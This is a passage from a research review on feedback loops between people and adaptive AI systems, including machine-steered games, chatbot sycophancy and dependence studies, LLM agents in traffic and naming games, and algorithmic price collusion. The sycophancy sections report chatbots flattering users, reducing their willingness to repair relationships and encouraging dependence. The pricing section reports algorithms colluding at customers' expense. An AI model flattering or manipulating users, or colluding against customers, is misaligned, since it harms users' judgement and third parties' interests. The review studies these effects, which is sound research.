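In three experiments, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, did let both parties adapt to each other. Each experiment had 20 participants. A person moved a cursor across the screen, from h = −1 at the left edge to h = 1 at the right, while the machine chose a number m that the person could not see. The screen showed a bar whose height depended on both choices, and the person's task was to keep it as small as possible. The bar represented the person's cost, and the machine had a cost of its own:

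- Person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- Machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, and the machine with both at 0. Their interests are therefore neither the same nor directly opposed.

In the first experiment, the machine moved m in whatever direction reduced its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, m stayed at −0.2, its value in the Nash equilibrium, and people found their best reply, which is also −0.2. At the fastest speed, m copied the cursor, so the person controlled both numbers. The person's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. People's choices moved to 0.2 as the machine sped up. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, and the person can reach it without knowing that another agent is involved.

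In the second experiment, the machine shifted its number slightly, measured how far the cursor moved in response, and adopted the rule that would be best if people kept responding in that way. But people adapted to the new rule. Over ten repetitions, play shifted towards an equilibrium in which each side is right about how the other responds. This benefited the person at the machine's expense. (The shift was statistically significant in the two sides' response rules, but not in the positions they chose.)

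The third experiment used a simpler method with a very different result. The machine set m = L × h and tried two slightly different values of L in consecutive 20-second trials. It then moved L towards whichever had given it the lower cost, and repeated the process. With this rule, the person's cost includes the term

(10 − 22L)h/75

This term rewards moving the cursor to the right when L is 1, but it is zero when L is 5/11, and the person's best position is then the centre of the screen. That makes h and m both 0, which is the machine's optimum. By the last repetition, the machine's costs were not significantly different from their minimum, although L had not fully reached 5/11.

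The table gives the costs that the formulas imply at each predicted outcome.

| What the machine does | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the cursor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Replies to its estimate of the person's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule to reduce its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

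An outcome can therefore depend on both parties' response rules at first and end up under the control of one of them, if that party can experiment on the other and change its own rule accordingly. The value 5/11 comes from the person's costs, so someone with different costs would require a different L. But the machine could find that L in the same way, and the cursor would still end up in the centre.

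The machine in the third experiment gained control because it learned how changes to its own rule affected the final result, without ever estimating what the person wanted. A company that tests two versions of an app and keeps the more profitable one follows much the same procedure. Knowing how the other party responds isn't enough by itself, since the machine in the second experiment learned that too and did worse.

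The value of the person's cost function was also a third lower under the machine's control than at the Nash equilibrium, so this was not the worst outcome for the person. The conditions favoured the machine, because people spent 10 to 14 minutes on the task for a fixed $2 and could not see what the machine was doing. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who reasoned about the machine's strategy could reduce its advantage, though the machine could then reason one step further.

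### Flattery and judgement

Users' opinions affect a chatbot's replies, and the replies affect what users think and whether they come back. Developers may then retrain the model on users' ratings, which affects later replies. Randomised studies have mostly tested how replies affect users.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their headline figure is that the models did so 49% more often than people. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the graph for general advice questions compares the models with a human baseline of 39%.

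Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined a dilemma in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other participants did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship.

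These experiments test how the chatbot affects the user's judgement. They didn't include a neutral chatbot, so they don't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

After the live chat, participants rated the sycophantic version as better and more trustworthy, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. These preferences could encourage developers to make models more sycophantic, but the experiment measured intentions after one conversation, and nobody retrained a model.

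In one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change their judgements. In the face experiment, the same kind of label made people much more willing to defer. People may reasonably trust a trained network more than a stranger to read 12 faces in half a second, but they have no such reason to defer to it about their own quarrels.

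Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings in 30 decision tasks with 1,500 participants. Most of the experts he surveyed had not predicted this. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more arguments for the side the user already favoured, but the information in its advice generally had more influence than the flattery. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect.

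This study covers both how the user's opinion affects the reply and how the reply affects the user's decision. On average, one pass through this loop weakened the user's initial leaning. The result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a critical one and still better than none. But it is evidence against assuming that sycophancy alone is enough to start the kind of spiral the Bayesian model produces, in which flattery can crowd out all information.

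### Weeks of conversation

Longer trials can show whether such effects build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest study lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups each discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a different version of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and the fourth had no chatbot.

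People who used the sycophantic version preferred friends and family over the chatbot for advice less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other about 56% of the time, so the groups overlap almost completely. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or how well they felt that others understood them.

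The preference for the chatbot appeared early and persisted, rather than growing steadily. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every session, so the chatbot could adapt to a person within a conversation but not from one to the next. Their trial therefore tests how repeated flattery affects people, but not the longer feedback loop in which the chatbot also adapts to them across sessions.

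In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from colder to warmer. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers also randomised whether the model could use a person's earlier chats. Access to those chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, so its adaptation between sessions doesn't explain the changes in those ratings.

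At first, people found the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions also reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. Part of the rise in sadness may reflect the study's design, since it occurred mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

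The usual evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so those whose month was going badly may have talked more. The data fit equally well with chatbot use worsening these outcomes, the reverse, or each reinforcing the other.

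In that trial, when usage time was held constant, people given a voice version were slightly less lonely than those given text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the voices made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice, against 4.4 for text), so this comparison leaves out any effect the voices had through longer use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes.

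Randomly assigning topics gives better evidence on what people come to want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also reports a 28-day trial with three kinds of topic. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, compared with 10% among those free to choose. The paper concludes that such support shifts preferences even in people who did not choose it, which would mean that past use affects future demand.

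In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) combine the work of Cheng, Fang, Glickman and their colleagues into a single proposed loop, in which vulnerable users meet affirming chatbots, use them for longer and suffer more harm. They note that Fang's results on usage do not establish cause. The studies they combine also involved different people, tasks and systems, so the full loop remains a hypothesis.

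### From users back to the model

The link from users' preferences to the next version of the model is the least tested. When 500 people in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues tried all three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. In Schwardmann's decision tasks, people did not prefer more sycophancy. People's preference for sycophancy may therefore depend on whether they want comfort or help with a decision.

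The timing of ratings also matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings from the first conversation would have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot almost threefold. Training on such ratings could make models warmer than people want in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Training on users' ratings could explain this rise, but so could a deliberate choice by developers. Schwardmann, by contrast, found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic.

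Experiments on models alone suggest that repeated training need not amplify a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained models over several cycles on text from earlier versions, and the traits studied mostly did not grow. They could grow when the training rewarded preferred answers and each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the original model. The paper suggests that sycophancy could plausibly grow this way if a company keeps updating the same model on feedback from users who like agreement.

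## Experiments with groups of people and AI agents

Each member of a group reacts to what all the others did together, rather than to a single partner, and agents that run on the same model may all react in the same way at once. Researchers have put people and machines together in experiments involving traffic, puzzles, shared funds, bargaining and markets. A traffic game from September 2026 shows in the most detail how such a group can get stuck in a state that suits almost nobody.

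### Two roads and a warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of commuters choose between two identical roads every morning. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which is about 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 with half the traffic and 100 with all of it.

Let p be the share of commuters on one road. The mean travel time weights each road's time by its share:

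p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²)

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², the mean is

60 + 160(p − ½)²

An even split therefore gives the lowest average, 60 minutes. A 60–40 split adds 1.6 minutes to it, and a 90–10 split adds 25.6. If 50 commuters each tossed a coin, chance imbalances would raise the average to 60.8 minutes.

The first groups each had 50 AI agents and no people. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode off. Each choice was a separate call to the model, with a prompt containing the rules, the roads the agent had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and that day's traffic broadcast. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

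| Broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing road each day | Mean trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Both roads' times from the day before | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| Tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| Tip plus warning | 4% | 7% | 95 |

The warning was one extra sentence telling agents that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to the emptier road, which might then fill up.

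Trips were almost equally slow under the first and last broadcasts, but for opposite reasons. Without any report, agents who had a slow trip nearly always changed road, and the crowd moved back and forth. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next day, so a departure of 4 from an even split grew to 23 in the other direction. The magnitude of the loop gain was therefore far above 1 until almost no agents were left to move. With the warning, about 96% of the agents were on the same road, and they stayed there.

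### Why the crowd stayed put

This crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent on the crowded road could save almost 69 minutes by switching alone. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be one of four on the other road and take 26.4 minutes. But none of the ten groups left this state, even when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to round 100.

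The broadcast and the agents' response to it sustained the crowded state. Almost every warned agent avoided the road named in the tip, so that road stayed empty, and the next day's broadcast named it again with the same warning. The agents' response made this forecast wrong every day, whereas people's response to the festival forecast described earlier made it come true. The crowded state was a fixed point of the agents' response rules, although each agent had a strong incentive in the game to leave.

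Lack of information explains only part of this. An agent that had spent five days on the crowded road had no record of how fast the other one was. But the few agents that took the empty road almost always returned to the crowded one the next day, even though their trip had taken less than half an hour. When Ezaki and colleagues added both roads' times to the tip with the warning, the mean trip fell only from 95 minutes to 86, and 87% of the agents still avoided the emptier road.

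The agents' stated reasons fit this account. In the one run for which the researchers classified the reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its choice.

In five runs, the researchers replaced the warned tip with plain travel times at round 31, which ended the pattern at once. Almost all the agents then moved to the empty road together, making that round about as slow as the ones before. The swings shrank over the next few rounds, and trips settled at 67 to 74 minutes.

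### Who gets the warning, and which model reads it

Warning a minority of agents led to much shorter trips than warning everyone. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received the previous day's times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. The two messages have opposite effects. About 70% of agents who see the times take the emptier road, compared with about 4% of those who see the warning. If 30% of the group gets the warning, about 50% of the whole group takes the emptier road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%).

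Real runs near that mix were less balanced than calculated, because the share still varied from day to day. A planner would have little reason to target the warning so carefully, since sending everyone the plain tip also gave 64 minutes.

Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also avoided the emptier road more after the warning, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively. Given the tip alone, only about a quarter of these agents followed it, and their trips already took around 86 and 79 minutes. None of their runs met the criterion for a "frozen" group (high imbalance, little switching and a lasting majority on one road), although three of the Claude runs narrowly missed it.

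Letting a model reason before it answered had no consistent effect. For GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning cut the warned groups' trips from about 92 minutes to 70 at the low setting and 75 at the medium setting. For the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning made trips longer. Luna's groups took 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning when the model did not reason, but 92 and 90 at its default reasoning setting, where all ten runs froze. The tip alone was enough to cause this, probably because agents that reason about other drivers can work out what the warning says without being told.

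The prompt may have encouraged this, because in every condition it included an instruction to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. Small changes in wording also affected trip times. One paraphrase of the warning left them at 95 minutes, while another reduced them to 83.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people for twelve all-human groups of 20, who played 40 rounds for a bonus that grew as their own trips got shorter. Six groups saw the previous day's times, and six saw the tip plus the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if each person had chosen by coin toss. With the same messages, groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

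The people had habits that lasted through the session, however, rather than choosing at random. Some took the emptier road nearly every day and others hardly ever did. Of the 120 people who saw the warning, 11 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents. On average people followed it 51% of the time. Their differences probably kept the roads balanced, a form of decentralised coordination that needs no skill at forecasting. But the experiment did not test this by varying how much the people differed.

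*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a game where a group has to converge on a target number. People reached the target faster when they learned how far off they were as well as in which direction. Groups of language models gained little or nothing from the extra detail, overreacted to feedback and kept switching. GPT agents on the two roads also switched constantly, and in both games the agents reacted too strongly or too similarly for the group to do well. But a single sentence almost stopped the switching on the roads, so it is not a fixed trait of these models.

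The main experiment mixed 240 other people with agents in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received both the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The first and last rows of the table come from the separate all-human and all-agent groups.

| Agents among 20 players | People following the tip | Mean trip, whole group | Mean trip, people | Mean trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
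| 0 | 51% | 62 | 62 | – |
| 5 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 83% | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 91% | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | – | 96 | – | 96 |

With 15 agents on one road and 5 people on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, close to the actual result. People learned from experience to take the emptier road. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of the people took it in rounds 2 to 5, and 95% in the last ten rounds. They did not need to know who was on the other road. When asked afterwards what share of the players was AI, people in groups with 25%, 50% and 75% AI players guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average.

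People's move to the empty road helped the agents as well as themselves. According to the formula, trips would have taken about 59 minutes for people and about 86 for agents if people had kept the habits of the all-human groups and the agents had kept theirs. The move shortened people's trips by about 16 minutes and the agents' by about 6. The agents still had longer trips than people because they didn't adapt. Any one of the 15 could have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44 by changing road.

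People could compensate only up to a point. If 10 of the 20 players all take one road, the other 10 can even out the split by taking the other, but if 15 do, the most even split possible is 15 to 5. The groups with 15 agents came close to that split.

The study has several weaknesses. The all-human and all-agent groups ran at different times, and only the people had money at stake. Only the agents' instructions included a reminder to think about other drivers. Groups that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents in a group was partly related to when its participants arrived.

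The researchers organised the 24 groups into eight sets of three, and in every set imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with 5. This gives p = 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some sets shared recruitment sessions, and treating linked sets as single units raises p to 0.06 or 0.25, the lowest values possible with so few units. The difference is still hard to dismiss, because every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with fewer.

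The result may not extend to other conditions, because the mixed groups used one model without reasoning, on two identical roads, with feedback after every trip. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing groups that combine several models, which might react less uniformly. They also raise the possibility that clients would lose out if agents like these travelled or booked for them. No client lost anything in the game, where the 80 minutes were assigned to a seat.

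### Bots that make mistakes on purpose

Machines can also supply variety that a human group lacks. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game, each played on a network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change at any time, and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to make sure no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner the group succeeded.

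Groups can get stuck in this game even when each player chooses sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange and a purple neighbour. Whatever colour either one picks will match a neighbour's, so neither has a reason to change. To get the group unstuck, someone has to make a move that looks like a mistake. If one of the two turns orange, for example, the clash moves to an orange neighbour, who may have a free colour to switch to.

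In most sessions, three bots took the place of three people. The bots chose a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition, and otherwise picked the colour that clashed least with their neighbours. The condition also determined whether they occupied the best-connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. The 30 all-human sessions had a median time of 232.4 seconds, and 20 of them finished within the limit. When the bots chose at random 10% of the time and occupied the best-connected positions, the median was 103.1 seconds and 17 of 20 sessions finished within the limit.

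None of the other eight arrangements differed significantly from the all-human sessions. If the nine tests were independent, at least one result this strong (p = 0.015) would occur by chance about one time in eight. A follow-up with 340 new people who knew they were playing with bots provides better evidence. Their times were statistically indistinguishable from those of the first group.

The bots also changed how people played with one another. Central bots that never chose at random made the people less random too, and conflicts that nobody could resolve locally lasted longer. Bots with 30% randomness made the whole network less stable. With 10% randomness, people in central positions became more willing to try odd colours while people at the edge became steadier, and deadlocks became shorter even between people with no direct link to a bot. People were nevertheless less satisfied with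 their neighbours the noisier the bots were.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, studied the same kind of puzzle with only artificial players and found that the benefit of randomness depends on how it enters their decisions and on the make-up of the population. Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game about contributing to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, although it usually declines.

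Later experiments used language models instead of simple bots. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess so far. Games that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.8 on average, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 72.8 for a mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1.

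The mixed games also did better than the human-only ones on average, but only because they improved sooner; the human-only games had caught up by the last two rounds. Most of the gain in the mixed games was in the AI agents' scores, while people's scores hardly changed. The agents' guesses became more varied and more accurate once they had human guesses to start from. When the agents worked alone, they stayed close to the hint even when it was poor, and only 37% of the words in a game were unique.

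Li and colleagues based their game on an earlier study, *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024), which used simple bots that combined human guesses. According to Li and colleagues, these bots helped modestly with the easier words. In the human-AI condition of the 2026 study, neither game created a feedback loop with any individual, because each person played only one round of a given game and never saw what later players did with their guess. The results concern what a mix of people and AI agents produces as ideas pass along a chain.

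### Sharing with a bot, and bargaining with one

Everyone in the colouring game wants the same thing, but cooperation is harder when each member gains by leaving the work to the others. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether a bot in the group makes people less generous. Three people and one bot each received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and split it equally among the four, so each token contributed earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the giver.

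The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI. They also programmed the bot to give everything, match the group's previous average, or give nothing. The six resulting conditions separate the effect of the label from that of the bot's behaviour. After each of the ten rounds, players saw only the group's total contribution and their own payoff.

Neither factor made much difference among the 236 participants. Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to 30 to 40 in every condition. The estimated gap between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted less cooperation with an AI, but they conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 tokens. Each person's contribution depended mainly on their own previous contribution and, to a lesser extent, on what the others had given.

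That interval is probably too narrow. It treats the participants as independent, but the three people in a group respond to one another, so the evidence comes from only about 80 independent groups. The regression also estimates the effect of the bot's strategy with the others' total previous contribution held constant, although a generous bot would influence people mainly by raising that total. But the raw averages also overlapped, so the bot's strategy can't have changed people's contributions much. It still had a large effect on their earnings. A bot that gave nothing left each person 37.5 tokens a round poorer than one that gave everything.

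Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label had so little effect because nobody could tell who had given what. A later experiment, in which players could single each other out, is consistent with this. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points a round, and any two of them could make a deal without the third. All the players were people, but some appeared to their opponents with an AI label.

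In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion. Players labelled AI were part of 83.5% of agreements, against 88.2% for players labelled human. But when a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, the first offer averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as a delegate acting for a person.

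People were therefore penalized when others believed they were machines or had machines acting for them. Together, the two experiments show that people do not always cooperate less with bots. They do not prove that anonymity protects AI members of a group, because they differ in task as well as feedback, with one about contributing and the other about dividing.

### A person against a pricing algorithm

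Rival sellers can gain by cooperating at their customers' expense. If the two farms in the earlier example each held back 10 of their 40 crates, the price would rise from $40 to $60 and each would earn $1,800 instead of $1,600. Economists call such a price *supracompetitive*, meaning it is above the single-round Nash equilibrium. Each farm would be tempted to sell a few more crates, so the arrangement lasts only if something discourages extra sales.

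*Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) paired people with an algorithm in a market where two sellers choose quantities. The pairs settled into collusion after about 400 rounds, compared with about 800 for pairs of people in an earlier experiment by other researchers. In the last phase, the algorithm earned 70.30 a round and the person earned 64.80. Two people who colluded earned 68.53 each, and an equal split of the highest joint profit would have given each seller 69.00.

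The person in a mixed pair thus did worse than a person who colluded with another person, and the algorithm did better than it would have with an equal share of perfect collusion. The theory behind the algorithm predicted an unequal split of roughly this size (71.75 to 66.14), so the algorithm's advantage came from its design. The comparison of speeds is less reliable, because the human pairs came from a different study and may have differed in other ways.

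Many current pricing programs learn their strategy instead. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants hand their pricing to an algorithm that had been trained against other algorithms in a simulated market, where it learned to respond to a rival's deviation in a way that made collusion worthwhile for both sides. The algorithm did not keep learning in the laboratory, because this kind of learning is too slow for a session with people. Such a design shows how people adapt to a trained algorithm, but not how the algorithm adapts to them. Experiments in which AI agents set all the prices can run long enough to include adaptation in both directions.

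### One car in a traffic wave

On a busy road, traffic can stop and start for no visible reason. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and the disturbance travels backwards through the line. Suppose that each driver on a circular track changes speed by 5% more than the car ahead did. After 21 such drivers, a small change is 1.05²¹, or about 2.8, times as large when it returns to its starting point. This loop gain is above 1, so the wave grows. If a twenty-second car passes on only a fifth of any change, the gain falls to about 0.56 and the wave dies out. (The sketch leaves out reaction time, which makes real waves worse.)

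In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with real drivers by putting more than 20 cars on a circular track in Tucson, Arizona. Waves appeared consistently when people drove all the cars, and controlling the speed of a single car damped them. The team's poster, *Control of Vehicular Traffic Flow via Low Density Autonomous Vehicle*, reports that with one of the controllers, variation in speed fell by 80.8%, braking events by 98.6% and fuel use by 39.8%, while the number of cars passing a point rose by 14.1%.

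The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Track testing suggests stop-and-go freeway traffic can be controlled* (2019) describes this result as a 40% fuel saving with as few as 5% automated vehicles. The figure fits the track test, but it is risky to assume the same saving on motorways. *Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles* reports savings of up to 20% in a related test with 22 human drivers and one automated car.

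A circular track also favours the method, because every disturbance comes back to the controlled car, which can damp it again on each lap. On an open road the disturbance never returns, and a new wave can build up among the drivers behind. If each car amplified a change by 5%, it would be 11 times as large after 50 cars. Drivers on a motorway can also pull into the gap that a smoothly driven car leaves ahead of it. The University of Illinois' *Experiments show few self driving cars can dramatically improve traffic flow* names denser traffic and lane changes as the team's next step.

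Researchers have since tested the method on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 Nissan Rogues with AI-powered cruise control over five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes one part of this test, in which a single automated car drove in one of the four lanes. Roadside sensors that track every vehicle recorded smaller swings in speed and smaller differences between cars.

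This is encouraging because the other drivers were ordinary commuters. But these drivers can't repeat the run, as drivers on a track can, so it is harder to know what the traffic would have done without the car. Such tests are also rare. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) describes the 100-car experiment as insightful but expensive and laborious. It also reports that one promising method, in which a car slows down early to absorb an approaching jam, had not yet been tested in the field.

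### When machines steady a group, and who pays

Machines helped these groups when the way they responded to others made up for a weakness in how people responded. Drivers amplified one another's braking, and the automated car passed on less of it. Players in the colouring game got stuck, and the noisy bots helped them get unstuck. Neither rule would work in the other setting. A car that braked at random a tenth of the time would start traffic waves instead of stopping them, and a very steady bot in the colouring game prolonged the deadlocks.

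By the same logic, if 70% of the people had rushed to whichever road was emptier, a minority of warned GPT agents that always avoided it would have evened out the traffic. But the actual commuters were already balanced. A few agents did no harm because people adjusted to them, but 15 were too many for them to offset.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on human, AI and mixed groups in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. They reach a compatible conclusion, that variety tends to help groups that need to explore, up to the point where it causes friction or instability. They also caution that a finding about one type of task may not carry over to another. This caution applies here because the clearest successes come from coordination problems in which the members' interests largely coincide.

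Whether members share interests also determines how evenly gains and losses are spread among them. In the colouring game, everyone's pay depended on how long the group took, and on a single-lane track no car can go faster than the one ahead for long, so all the cars have much the same average speed. On the two roads, in bargaining and in markets, one member can do well while another does badly, and a better group average may hide this.

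A party that is slow to adapt can gain or lose, depending on how the other side's best reply affects it. The GPT agents lost out by staying on their road, while the algorithm in the duopoly profited from a rule that favoured it. A seller who insists on a large quantity makes it worthwhile for the rival to sell less, like the farm that commits first. Agents that stay on one road make it worthwhile for people to leave it, but the agents still get in one another's way. In the market, much of the cost also falls on customers, who pay the higher price whichever seller gets the larger share.

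## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers do not have to recruit or pay AI agents, so they can run an all-AI group for thousands of rounds, return it to an earlier round, and change one sentence of its instructions. They have mostly used such groups to study conventions, where any choice works as long as everybody makes the same one, and prices, where agreement among sellers costs customers money.

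### How a group settles on a name

In the *naming game*, a standard model of how conventions arise, two randomly chosen members of a group each pick a name from the same list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Then another random pair plays. Each player remembers its own recent encounters but never sees the group as a whole.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play the game with ten letters of the alphabet as names. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters and did not mention a group. Matches were rare at first, but then one letter became more common and all the agents adopted it. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a letter by round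 15. Groups using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and lists of 26 letters also ended in agreement. The agents coordinated without central control and with very little to help them, since the points rewarded them only for matching their current partner.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. Individual agents' preferences can cause this. For example, when agents can choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly pick A first, and the group settles on A. But groups also developed favourites when their members had none at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half, yet the groups settled on M more often than on Q.

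Ashery and colleagues traced this to how an agent reacts to its first two encounters. The table compares each history with the same history after Q and M are swapped. For an unbiased agent, the two columns would be the same.

| First two encounters | Then picks M | Mirror image: then picks Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Failed with Q, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
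| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The gap is widest after two failures, when the chance of picking M in the third encounter averages 56.3% across these eight histories. Agents that match on a letter almost always use it again, so each additional choice of M makes further matches on M more likely, and the preference for M grows until the whole group shares it.

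Ashery and colleagues conclude that studying agents in isolation will not easily reveal a collective bias. This is true of tests that look only at first choices. But the bias is in how agents respond to remembered encounters, so a tester can find it in a single agent by supplying the right histories, as in the table. Those histories are hard to find because two names and five remembered encounters allow 1,024 possible histories, and ten names allow ten billion.

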